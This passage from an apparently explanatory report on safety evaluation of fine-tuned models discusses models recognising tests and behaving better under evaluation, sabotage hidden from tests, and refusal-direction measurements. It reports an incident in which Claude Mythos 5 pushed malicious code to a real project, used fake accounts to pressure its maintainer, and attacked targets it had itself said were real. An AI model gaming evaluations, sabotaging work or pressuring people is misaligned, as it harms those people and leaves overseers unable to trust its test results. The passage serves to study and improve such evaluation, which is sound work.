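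If a developer repairs a model until it passes an alarm on 200 requests, the final score on those requests will tend to be too good, even if none of them was in the training data, because the developer used them to decide when to stop. The final test needs other prompts.

### When the model recognizes the test

Some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), they may behave differently when they do, which makes the results less reliable. This is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because training can change how often the model recognizes the test.

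Suppose a checkpoint recognizes a share $r$ of the test prompts as tests. If its safe-response rate is $g_{\text{rec}}$ on those and $g_{\text{unrec}}$ on the rest, the measured score is

$$g=r\,g_{\text{rec}}+(1-r)\,g_{\text{unrec}}$$

If only $r$ changes between M0 and checkpoint $k$, the measured change is

$$\Delta_k=(r_k-r_0)\,(g_{\text{rec}}-g_{\text{unrec}})$$

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of the requests it recognizes as tests and to 70% of the others. If the share of test requests it recognizes rises from 20% to 70%, its score rises from 75.6% to 89.6%. The model appears 14 points safer, but users who aren't testing it get harmful answers as often as before. Fine-tuning on customer data could also lower recognition and produce an equally large apparent loss. In that case, M0 was never as safe in ordinary use as its score suggested.

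This ambiguity has already arisen with leading commercial models. AISI (2026) reported that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the change.

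An evaluator can directly measure how well a model recognizes tests by mixing records of test sessions with records of real use and asking the model which are which. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a check of this kind, in which none of the tested models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data. For a fine-tuning sequence, the evaluator should repeat the check at every checkpoint, since M3 may recognize a test that M0 did not. If recognition has changed, the evaluator should compare scores from the most realistic tests.

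The check isn't conclusive, because a model may tell the two apart without saying so when asked. It's also unclear how much recognition matters for the open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters used in most studies of sequential fine-tuning, because the evidence here comes from much more capable models.

### Can behaviour show that values persist?

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still object that no set of answers can establish that a model has kept its values, because a model that only behaves well under test conditions could give the same answers. AISI similarly warns that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its current method of testing for sabotage might not catch this.

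Even a perfect score doesn't rule out harmful answers. If a model gives none in response to 240 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers on similar requests could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The score gives no guarantee for requests unlike those in the test.

Measurements inside the model don't yet reliably show whether it is safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay turned this direction away from M0's by about the same amount, with cosine similarities of 0.74 and 0.72 (1 would mean no change). Yet ordinary fine-tuning produced the most dangerous model, with an ASR of 69.6%, and supervised replay produced the safest, with an ASR of 1.0%.

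In Llama, deleting the refusal direction while the model wrote its answers removed 69% of refusals at M0 and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. The replay model refused at least as reliably as M0, apparently through a different internal mechanism. The experiment covered only one layer and 60 prompts, so the original mechanism may have moved rather than disappeared. Still, the result supports the sceptic by suggesting that a model can keep a behaviour while the mechanism behind it changes.

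The objection limits what a good score can prove, but a bad score is much more informative. If someone claims that a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, a clear rise in harmful answers refutes the claim, once the evaluator has ruled out chance and judge error. This holds whether training erased the refusal behaviour or only suppressed it.

A model's belief that it's in a test doesn't excuse a failure either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions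 a simulation.
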